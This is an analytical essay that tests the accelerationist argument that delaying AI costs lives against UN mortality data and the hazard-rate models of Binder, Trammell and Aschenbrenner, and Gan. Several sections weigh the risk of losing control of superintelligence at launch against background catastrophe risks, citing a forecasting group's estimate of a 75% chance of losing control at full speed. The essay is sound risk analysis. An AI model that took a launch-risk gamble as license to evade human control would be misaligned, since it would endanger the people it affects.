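# The accelerationist claim that delaying AI costs lives, checked against the numbers

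## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

Opponents of limits on artificial intelligence often argue that delay kills people. They say advanced AI would cure diseases, prevent accidents and defend against pandemics and wars, so every month of delay means deaths it would have prevented, and whoever slows it down is partly to blame. They use this argument against a slowdown (slower development), a pause (a temporary stop) and a ban (a stop with no end date), though its strength differs greatly among the three. Most of the debate is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, because people's largest hopes and worst fears are about such systems.

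### Where the claim comes from

The movement most closely tied to the claim is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis traces its public start to a May 2022 tweet by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, as Studio Dirt reported. Verdon, who had worked in physics, recalled in a March 2023 Twitter conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), that he and a few friends had bonded over mocking AI safety and "EAs", the effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a serious danger. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who interviewed Verdon, describes e/acc as a cultural counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements".

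*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) bases its case for acceleration on physics and makes no claim about lives saved. It starts from dissipative adaptation, Jeremy England's idea that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and disperse more of that energy. On this account, life replicates because more copies disperse more energy, and intelligence is a faster way of finding energy to use. Firms and states are larger organisms of the same sort, and capitalism is the process that feeds the useful ones. The document then adds the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. Regulators reduce variance, so on this view they slow the adaptation of the whole civilisation. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* concludes that markets should be free to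 find uses for each new technology, and that people should follow the "will of the universe" by hurrying the process along.

Human survival is not the aim of e/acc. The text says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and it expects minds to move to other materials in order to spread to the stars. One commenter compared this to a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the universe has other plans for the patient's nitrogen. The comparison is a little unfair, since the text plainly favors medicine and progress, but it identifies a real gap, because the case for speed would be just as strong if AI never cured anybody.

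The claim about lives comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October 2023, says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented, had people not blocked its development, are "a form of murder". Beff Jezos and bayeslord head its list of the movement's patron saints. Andreessen's firm still promotes the text, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a discussion of it.

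Getting from "AI can save lives" to "murder" takes several premises. AI has to prevent a substantial number of deaths. Delaying its development has to delay that prevention by a similar amount of time. Causing the delay has to be morally like killing, not just harmful. And AI has to kill fewer people than it saves. Andreessen (2023) had defended this last premise four months before the manifesto, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is code, is not alive and has no goals.

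That denial explains why he never estimates how many lives would be lost to a slower pace, or how large any hazard is. The manifesto has plenty of other figures: inventors capture about 2% of the value they create, energy use should rise a thousandfold, and the planet could hold 50 billion people. If the danger from AI is zero, he doesn't need those estimates, because saving any lives at all is enough reason not to slow down. Anyone who thinks AI has even a small chance of killing everyone has to weigh the lives lost to delay against that risk, and the slogan includes neither figure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence is the most developed attempt to provide them.

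The claim that slowing AI costs lives tends to combine four arguments: AI could prevent ordinary deaths, AI could prevent catastrophes that have other causes, humanity could stop and then never build AI, and a rival could build it first. Each needs different evidence, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

### Ordinary deaths

On its plainest reading, Andreessen's sentence is about ordinary mortality, meaning deaths from ageing, disease, accidents and other everyday causes. He writes in the manifesto that AI can fix "scores of common causes of death" and names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. The selection is odd because only car crashes are an everyday cause, and it omits the diseases of old age, which kill far more people, even though the June essay had already promised help with "curing all diseases".

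*La paradoja de frenar la IA*, a September 2026 column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, makes the case with more care. It accepts that AI creates real dangers in hacking, fraud and biology, and supports controls on them. But it argues that harm from AI makes headlines, while nobody lists a medicine that arrives three years late among the victims of a regulation. Its example is a partnership between the AI company Anthropic and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which will use Anthropic's model Claude in developing medicines. The column makes a good point that people overlook the harm caused by delay, but it does not show how large that harm is.

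People on the other side of the policy question also accept that slowing AI could lead to more deaths. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan want the American government to prepare the option of slowing the automation of AI research, but they warn that nobody should take slowing lightly, because advances in AI could bring new cures for diseases.

How much a slowdown would hold back medicine remains in dispute. The day after the manifesto appeared, a columnist in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could go on using the existing ones, and those alone could still transform science and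 medicine. The lives lost to a slowdown would therefore be the additional lives that researchers could save with stronger models than with today's over the same period.

This is a fairly good reply to the claim that "any" deceleration costs lives. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks that the large gains, above all a treatment for ageing itself, need a system far beyond the present ones, because a slowdown at the frontier would postpone those gains. Much of the disagreement about ordinary deaths is over whether the medicine that matters needs superintelligence or mostly needs laboratories, trials and time.

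### Other catastrophes

Andreessen also claims that AI would protect people from large disasters. In the June essay he predicts that AI advisers will help commanders and political leaders make better decisions, which will cut deaths in war "dramatically". He wants governments and companies to use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence, against terrorists, and to address malnutrition, disease and climate change. He has "no question" that a world full of AI would be much safer than today's.

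In marginal notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objected to the part about war. He wrote that nations often kill large numbers of people on purpose, not for lack of information, and that a better adviser would help them do it. His objection applies more widely, since AI lowers a hazard only if it helps those who want to prevent the disaster more than those who want to cause it. El Espectador's columnist also sees that AI can help both sides, but concludes that less capability does not automatically mean less risk. A system that can find a flaw in software may exploit it or report it before an attacker arrives, and a system that understands biology better may help to detect a threat as well as to create one.

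Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Fist and Khan's essay, takes the more pessimistic view. He says he loves the technology but sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two through engineered viruses. He notes that AI can already design viruses not found in nature, and he leaves open whether a lone human, a cult or a rogue AI agent would release them.

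The pandemic he fears, one designed with AI, can be an argument for speed or for delay, depending on which model makes it possible. If a cult makes the virus with a model that already exists, stopping work on superintelligence won't prevent the pandemic, but stronger defensive AI might. If the cult needs a model that nobody has trained yet, slowing development removes the danger for as long as the slowdown lasts. To be confident in his conclusion, Andreessen would need to estimate how large these hazards are and whether AI increases or reduces them, and he does neither.

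### Never building it

A third worry is that a stop might never end. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that keeping civilisation in a static equilibrium is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". The manifesto similarly describes a society without growth descending into zero-sum thinking and internal fighting, then collapse, "and ultimately death". Both texts present the harm from stagnation as almost inevitable, but neither gives an estimate of how likely it is or how fast it would happen.

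A pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), proposes a mechanism by which a pause could cause a long delay. wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Reversing the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". wolajacy sees only two fundamental forces driving AI forward, Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and the growth of investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. wolajacy argues that a pause would break the momentum and frightened investors would be slow to return, so it "probably equals an AI winter", a long period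 in which the field loses funding and interest. Progress would then depend on Moore's law alone.

Unlike Andreessen, wolajacy grants that superintelligence might destroy humanity but argues that the alternative is worse. In principle, we can calculate which is worse.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had taken the other side on the same forum earlier that month. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she says a stop is unlikely to last an extremely long time, because people who think a technology is wonderful are unlikely to forget about it. She compares worrying about such a long stop to a person on fire refusing water in case he can never get warm again. She also admits that the disagreement seems so strange to her that she may be missing something.

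Wolajacy's mechanism, in which investors leave but Moore's law continues, supports the claim that superintelligence would come late, but not the headline claim that it would never come. AI went through winters in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and both ended. A permanent stop would require something more, such as a ban that governments can enforce and don't want to lift, or a disaster during the wait that ends the ability to build AI at all. The disaster case is the catastrophe argument again, over a longer period. So the worry that superintelligence will never be built is mostly about how long a stop would probably last and how much danger people would live through in the meantime.

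### A rival building it first

Most of the loudest objections to slowing AI in 2026 have little to do with saving lives. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown that might provide "an extra year or two". President Trump replied that the United States leads China and should keep its lead because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

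Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece from the same summer, makes a similar argument from the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified the treaty, and four more have built them since. The piece adds that an AI treaty would come too late, because Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites, and that unilateral disarmament does not work for a country under attack. Its argument does not involve cures. Andreessen had already written in the June essay that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance in it.

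| Text | Arguments it uses | Figure for lives or hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Beff Jezos and bayeslord | never building it | none |
| Andreessen, June 2023 essay | ordinary deaths, other catastrophes, a rival first | none |
| Andreessen, October 2023 manifesto | all four | none |
| Free Beacon | a rival first | none |
| El Espectador | ordinary deaths, other catastrophes | none |
| wolajacy | never building it | calls the risk from AI "moderate" |

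The rivalry argument may be right, but it is about who builds advanced AI, while the claim about lives is about how long people stay exposed to death and disaster before anyone builds it. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a two-player race with four inputs: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. The model has no input for death rates or the yearly chance of a pandemic.

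Someone who argues that slowing AI is futile because a rival will carry on cannot also blame the slowdown for all the deaths that occur during the delay. If the United States stops but Chinese developers still reach superintelligence on the original schedule, the cures also arrive on schedule, unless China withholds them, and the American pause causes few deaths.

It is unclear how much of its lead over China the United States would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. If American companies train fewer new models, Chinese ones have less to copy, so the author thinks a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people assume. Rivalry still affects the size of two risks that are already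 in the calculation. A careless rival could make the launch of superintelligence more dangerous, and a war over AI would be one of the catastrophes to which people remain exposed.

### How many people die

The number Andreessen left out is in the United Nations' estimates of world population, which are the standard source. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) gives the UN figure for 2024 as 62.39 million deaths, or 170,463 a day, which is about 118 a minute. Our World in Data uses the same UN series and gives 63 million deaths and 132 million births for 2025.

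The world's population was nearly 8.2 billion in mid-2024, according to a UN summary carried by Scoop. Dividing 62.39 million annual deaths by 8.2 billion gives 0.76% (own arithmetic), so roughly 0.75% of people die each year. At 62.39 million deaths a year, about 31 million people would die during a six-month delay and about 125 million during a two-year delay.

Those totals are upper limits on the number of ordinary deaths AI could have prevented during a delay. A two-year delay would mean 125 million more deaths only if AI would have prevented every death from its first day. If it would have prevented one death in ten, the figure is 12.5 million, which is still an enormous number of people. Advocates who quote the full daily toll leave out the fraction of deaths AI would have prevented, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

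The UN projects 122.9 million deaths in 2100, about twice the present number, so multiplying today's annual deaths by the length of a very long ban underestimates the total. People are also dying older. In 1995, 17% of deaths occurred at 80 or older, and the UN expects that share to pass half by the late 2050s. Safer cars will not help most of those people, so an AI would have to treat the diseases of old age, or ageing itself, to save them.

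### Yearly hazards and one-off risks

Comparing a death toll with the chance of a disaster needs some common measure, and the usual one is the hazard rate: the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The second half of the definition matters. Take a wooden house with a 1% chance each year of burning down. Its chance of burning within a century is not 100%, because a house that burns in the twelfth year cannot burn again in the fortieth. The chance of standing through one year is 99%, and through a hundred years it is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. So the house has a 63% chance of burning within the century. In general, with a constant yearly hazard h, the chance that the event happens within T years is

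1 − (1 − h)^T.

Some values (own arithmetic from that formula):

| Yearly hazard | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 63% |

A hazard that hardly matters during a two-year pause can be the main danger during a hundred-year ban. For example, a 10% chance over a century corresponds to about 0.105% a year if the danger stays constant. Real dangers vary (the risk of nuclear war was surely higher in October 1962 than in most years since), so a single yearly rate is an average of safer and more dangerous years.

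Ordinary mortality fits the same scale, but the 0.75% is an average over everyone alive, and almost nobody's own chance of dying this year equals it. The chance is a small fraction of that for a healthy ten-year-old and many times higher for a ninety-year-old. The average is good enough for estimating the harm of a delay to the world as a whole, but not for working out who gains from haste.

The debate centres on a comparison of two kinds of risk. A family living near a volcano that could erupt in any year faces a background hazard, or state risk, which lasts as long as they stay. Leaving for good by a dangerous mountain road carries a transition risk, because the drive could kill them but they make it only once. In the AI case, the background hazard is the yearly chance of a catastrophe not caused by launching advanced AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. The transition risk, or launch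 risk, is the one-off chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe.

Delaying AI can reduce the total risk if safety research makes the eventual launch safer. Suppose that the background hazard is 0.1% a year, that launching today carries a 5% risk, and that a successful launch removes the background hazard entirely. Waiting ten years adds about 1% of background risk. If safety research lowers the launch risk to 3% in that time, the total risk from waiting is 4.0%, and waiting is safer. If research lowers it only to 4.5%, the total is 5.5%, and launching today is safer. The inputs are invented and the totals are this report's own arithmetic, but any serious argument about timing has the same structure. An accelerationist who counts only catastrophes has to show either that the background hazard is high or that safety research is progressing slowly. The example also relies on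 the generous assumption that a successful launch removes all other dangers.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. Thresholds vary, and some start at a tenth of all people. A tenth of 8.2 billion is 820 million, or about thirteen years of ordinary deaths at once. The survivors can rebuild, and the same thing can happen again, whereas extinction can happen only once. Existential risk is broader than extinction because it also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects, as they would under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

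The yearly chance of one of these events cannot be substituted for the yearly chance of another. If only people now alive are counted, a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills a tenth of them and a 0.1% yearly chance of one that kills them all both give an expected toll of 8.2 million deaths a year. Comparing the 1% figure directly with the chance that AI causes extinction therefore exaggerates the danger of waiting tenfold. The exaggeration is much greater if people who would have been born later are also counted, because only extinction is certain to prevent all of those lives.

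## How long to wait when only catastrophe counts

One way to test the catastrophe argument is to assume that only humanity's survival matters. Ordinary deaths then don't count, and neither do disasters that leave enough people to rebuild. Few people believe that nothing else matters, but the assumption reduces the dispute to three numbers: the background hazard, the launch risk today, and how fast that risk falls with waiting.

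Damon Binder combined them in a short model in 2021. His condition for when waiting is worthwhile also appears in Bostrom's 2026 paper. Gan (2026) credits both Binder and Bostrom for the condition in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to pace AI companies.

### Binder's model

In this model, the background hazard b is the constant yearly chance of extinction from anything except the launch. Humanity's chance of surviving t years without launching is then e^(−bt), where e is about 2.718. This is the continuous version of the formula for the wooden house, and the two give nearly the same answer when the hazard is small.

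If people launch superintelligence in year t, they have to survive until then and also survive the launch. With q(t) for the launch risk in year t, the chance of doing both is

W(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − q(t)).

Binder assumes that safety research cuts launch risk by a constant proportion each year, so q(t) = q₀ × e^(−rt), where q₀ is the launch risk today and r is the safety progress rate. A fall of 10% a year means r = 0.105, because e^(−0.105) is 0.9.

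Now consider waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting, research lowers the launch risk by rq. Over the same year the background hazard takes away b × (1 − q) of the chance of success. The factor (1 − q) is there because a war that ends humanity next year only costs us the futures in which the launch would have gone well. Waiting therefore pays as long as

rq > b(1 − q), which is the same as q > b/(b + r).

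The quantity b/(b + r) is the break-even risk. Above it people should wait, and below it they should launch.

In Binder's example, the background hazard is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by 10% a year, so the break-even risk is about 1%. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But an accelerationist may be surprised that the break-even risk is so low, since many people in the field think today's launch risk is far above 1%.

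The model also gives the length of the wait. Suppose that launch risk today is 20% and the other inputs are Binder's (own arithmetic throughout the table):

| Launch after | Launch risk by then | Chance of extinction while waiting | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 2.9% | 96.2% |
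| 40 years | 0.3% | 3.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 years | almost 0% | 9.5% | 90.5% |

The best launch date is 29 years away, but the first decade of waiting brings most of the gain. After that, the curve is so flat that launching nine years before the best date or eleven years after it loses less than one percentage point. Even waiting a century is better than launching today.

Waiting forever is the only option the model rules out completely. A constant hazard, however small, eventually kills everyone, so any launch with some chance of success is better than none. The wait also has a limit that doesn't depend on how fast research goes. With a 20% launch risk today and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, it can't be worth waiting more than 223 years, because by then humanity would have had a 20% chance of dying out anyway (own arithmetic).

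Like the earlier example of a ten-year wait, the model assumes that a successful launch ends all other danger, which favors launching. Other assumptions matter less. Binder assumes that anyone who tries to build superintelligence succeeds, but he points out that the condition for waiting stays the same if attempts can fail, as long as the losses from failure are small. He leaves out futures with terrible suffering and treats all good futures as equally good.

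### The hazard that an immediate launch requires

Binder's formula goes from a hazard to an acceptable launch risk. For checking the accelerationist argument, it is more useful to run it backwards. Take somebody who wants to launch now, puts the launch risk at q, and appeals only to the catastrophes that AI would prevent. The background hazard has to be at least

b = qr/(1 − q).

If it is lower, waiting a little longer would improve humanity's chances. The table gives the hazard for two rates of safety progress, and the chance that this hazard would end humanity within a century (own arithmetic, using r = 0.105 and r = 0.01):

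| Launch risk today | Hazard needed if launch risk falls 10% a year | Over a century | Hazard needed if it falls 1% a year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% a year | 10% | 0.01% a year | 1% |
| 5% | 0.55% a year | 43% | 0.05% a year | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% a year | 69% | 0.11% a year | 11% |
| 20% | 2.6% a year | 93% | 0.25% a year | 22% |

Someone who puts launch risk at 10% and expects research to cut it by a tenth each year can justify launching now only if they believe humanity would probably not survive the century without superintelligence. Some people are that pessimistic, but they should say so, because this is a much stronger claim than that pandemics and wars are dangerous. Only extinction or something equally final counts here, so a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity matters only to the extent that it makes such an outcome more likely.

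An accelerationist can avoid this by putting the launch risk near zero, as Andreessen does. At a launch risk of 0.1%, a background hazard of about 0.01% a year is enough (own arithmetic).

Meeting the required hazard is also necessary but not sufficient for launching now to be the best choice. The condition only compares launching now with waiting slightly longer, and Binder notes that the chance of success can fall for a while before rising again. Suppose launch risk stays at 10% for fifteen years, until a discovery cuts it to 1%. During those years, waiting slightly longer adds background risk without making launch safer. But with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting for the discovery gives a 97.5% chance of surviving both dangers, against 90% for launching today (own arithmetic).

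### How fast launch risk falls

The break-even risks in the two halves of the table differ by a factor of about ten, and only the speed of safety research changed between them. Slower research strengthens the accelerationist's case. If launch risk falls by only 1% a year and the background hazard is 0.1%, the break-even risk rises from about 1% to about 9%, because waiting exposes people to the background hazard while barely making the launch safer.

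This is awkward for some people on both sides. Within this model, people who think controlling superintelligence is almost hopeless have less reason to wait for a solution, unless they expect a breakthrough or faster progress. An accelerationist who predicts that AI will soon transform every field of science needs some reason why it would do little for safety research.

Nobody knows how fast launch risk would fall. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, so he takes his numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the hazard in 2.9 months. At Binder's rate of 10% a year, halving launch risk takes about 6.6 years, roughly 27 times as long (own arithmetic). If launch risk halved every 2.9 months, a person who puts it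 at 10% and wants to launch now would need to think humanity has about a 27% chance of dying out within twelve months.

That figure is the most optimistic one here, and it describes an effort that no company makes. It is mainly useful for showing that r depends on what people do with the delay. In one of the pauses that the AI Futures Project lists, a company uses all its computing power to serve customers. As Gan models that pause, dedicated safety research stops along with everything else. If no safety work continued elsewhere, r would be zero, and the wait would add exposure without making the launch any safer. The case for waiting is strongest in a different version, which moves the computing power from capability research to safety research.

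Launch risk could even rise during a delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes a hardware overhang, in which chips keep getting cheaper while nobody builds superintelligence. More groups could then afford to build it, including groups too small to have a safety team, and their competition would be harder to control. He adds that a war between great powers could make cooperation on AI much harder and so make the launch more dangerous. In the model, either of these lowers r and might make it negative, in which case waiting is never worthwhile. An accelerationist who can show that delay makes the launch more dangerous therefore doesn't need to show that the background hazard is high. McAleese himself suggests slowing down hardware as well, rather than hurrying.

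Binder's model also explains why a government might want to launch before humanity as a whole should. A nuclear war can destroy a country without ending the species, so a government that cares mostly about its own survival faces a higher hazard. If it puts that hazard at 1% a year, its break-even risk is about 9%, against about 1% for humanity (own arithmetic, with launch risk falling by 10% a year). Binder draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this. Publishing a safety technique could increase the danger, if it brings launch risk below the government's threshold while it is still above humanity's. (If the government was about to reach its threshold anyway, the technique still helps.)

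### Hurrying through the dangerous years

Binder keeps the background hazard constant until the launch. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let it change with technology. Some inventions make the world more dangerous, such as tools for engineering viruses, and others make it safer, such as vaccines and ways to detect new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that even if the next inventions raise the hazard, faster progress usually doesn't reduce humanity's chance of surviving in the long run.

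Their argument starts from the assumption that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the yearly hazard at that level. Adding up the hazard over all time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Technology passes through each level once, so one can add up the risk level by level:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA.

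The risk people run at a given level is inversely proportional to the speed of progress there. If progress is twice as fast, they spend half as long at that level and run half the risk.

Suppose, using numbers we made up for illustration, that technology passes through three stages of 20 years each, with annual risks of catastrophe of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.05%, after which the world is safe. The cumulative risk is 2% + 4% + 1% = 7%. At double speed, each stage lasts ten years and the total is 3.5%. People who live through the acceleration may still think it's a disaster, because the most dangerous stage begins in year 10 instead of year 20. Over the first 20 years, acceleration does raise their risk, from 2% to 3%.

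In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the consequence that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. So the argument doesn't automatically support Andreessen, who talks about the lives AI would save soon.

If the hazard never falls toward zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. If the hazard falls fast enough, survival is possible and acceleration makes it more likely. Stopping technology forever would keep the hazard at whatever level it had reached, so catastrophe would eventually happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly resetting the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs each time, and eventually one would end in catastrophe.

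This result applies only to speeding up everything at once, which is its most important limit for AI policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a second factor. That factor stands for policies and safety tools that improve with time, regardless of how fast the technology advances. Accelerating the technology alone can then turn a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one and reduce the chance of survival to zero.

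A pause on superintelligence is closer to this counterexample than to a slowdown of all technology, because its supporters want to delay one invention while vaccines, disease monitoring and research on controlling AI continue. We can't tell from an argument for speeding up all progress whether that one delay is a mistake. It is a better argument against degrowth, or against a pause so broad that it also slows medicine and safety research.

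### Why a richer world might be safer

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it falls because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while their lives and their future become more valuable to them, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises while people are poor enough to accept dangerous technologies and falls once they are rich enough to pay for protection. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, a term they also use when pollution grows and then shrinks as a country develops.

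In the model, a planner decides what share x of potential consumption to allow, and the rest pays for safety. The hazard of catastrophe is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the planner's sacrifices grow fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain even under the planner's best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate in macroeconomics.

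They then simulate the path, starting from a hazard today of about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. In the simulation, the hazard rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines, and humanity's chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for skipping a whole decade. An extra launch risk of more than about 1.1 percentage points would outweigh it (own arithmetic). A much larger risk would be acceptable if the alternative were never launching, rather than launching a little later. A successful launch in Binder's sense would remove all the remaining risk in the simulation, so any launch risk under 35% would be better than never launching.

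### When the advance itself is the danger

The danger from superintelligence might come from launching it rather than from its continued existence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ, as well as on the level of technology. If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows, like each pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Acceleration then brings the risks forward without changing their total. If ζ is above 1, inventions are more dangerous when they come close together, so acceleration raises the total risk. If ζ is below 1, acceleration lowers the total risk.

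When all the risk comes from advancing, a complete stop is the safest path, whereas in the earlier result it was fatal.

Adding the planner makes acceleration look better, because faster progress leads to more spending on safety. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk for any ζ below 5, given the simulation's values (own arithmetic from their condition, ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)). But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this result, because the model assumes that one safety measure can protect against several experiments at once, as testing wastewater for viruses might. That assumption doesn't hold for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy. It would hold for AI if a single method could make many different systems safe, which is hard to know in advance.

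Gan's paper applies the same distinction to AI systems alone. Models already in use carry some hazard for every month they run, and each step to a stronger model carries a hazard of its own. Spreading the same steps over more months increases the first hazard and leaves the second unchanged. Slowing down is worth it in his model only because safety research can lower both hazards in the meantime. In his scenario, the chance of losing control of AI at full speed is 75%. If the company first devotes all its computing power to safety and then follows its original development path up to a year late, the chance falls to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which that plan meets his limits on danger and delay. But the 75% is a forecasting group's judgment, and the result can't be more reliable than that judgment.

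The newest version of the growth paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), claims that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, takes this as proof that caution fails, saying that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe" and that people escape risk by outrunning it. The first statement is true of a permanent freeze with a constant hazard, but it has almost no bearing on a short pause. 2PM also quotes the paper's point that faster growth makes the transition more dangerous if risk grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, which undercuts 2PM's own reading.

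In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner already said that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth comes from reaching the point where regulation is strict. They write that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as saying that people should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, and that if this is his view, their paper does not support it.

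### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that danger will fall as technology advances. Several writers on existential risk believe in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the non-AI reasons for this belief are too weak. He considers the Kuznets curve the best of them, according to Riley Harris's summary of a later version of the argument.

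Thorstad was criticising an early version of the model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Aschenbrenner wrote that version alone and built it around a consumption sector and a safety sector. In Harris's summary, Thorstad objects that this model makes consumption the source of existential risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. He thinks it unclear whether having more people work on safety would be enough to control such risks. And even if the model correctly describes what a society should do, real societies may not do it.

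Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that the current model is robust to his criticism. They are largely right about the source of the risk, because the hazard now depends directly on technology. If people keep consuming the same share of what technology makes possible, the hazard grows as technology advances.

The model assumes that safety spending can control the risk. It requires β to be larger than α, which means that a society could always lower the hazard by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all further growth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend this assumption by arguing that if it were false, only a collapse of consumption could prevent catastrophe, and the speed of growth would make no difference to survival. This is a fair reason to study the case where safety spending works, but it isn't evidence that safety spending does work.

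They concede that the result assumes the best possible policy, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from it. But they write that slowing technology reduces the total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. A race between companies to build superintelligence with little regulation might well be such a failure.

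Even if Thorstad is right, slowing down isn't necessarily better. If the hazard never falls, humanity dies out eventually at any speed, but speed can still change how long it survives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that when survival forever is impossible, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy, because a society that stops at a low level of technology might face a tiny hazard for a very long time.

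Readers of Harris's summary complained that Thorstad had left out advanced AI, the main reason many people expect the danger to end. Binder's model includes this effect, but only by assuming that a successful launch ends the danger. An accelerationist who relies on that assumption doesn't need the Kuznets curve, but does need a reason to believe that superintelligence would make the world safe and keep it safe.

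### Dangers from other new technologies

A reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post *Existential risk and economic growth* objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard should drop to near zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. The size of the drop would depend on how much of the hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, rather than from things not yet invented.

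In a 2022 paper, McAleese tries to separate the two, mostly with estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. He estimates that existing dangers, including nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and asteroids, carry a total existential risk of about 0.003% a year. He guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. A year of delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese concludes that if these existing dangers were the only ones besides AI, people could wait a thousand years without much risk building up. The total over that time would be about 3% (own arithmetic).

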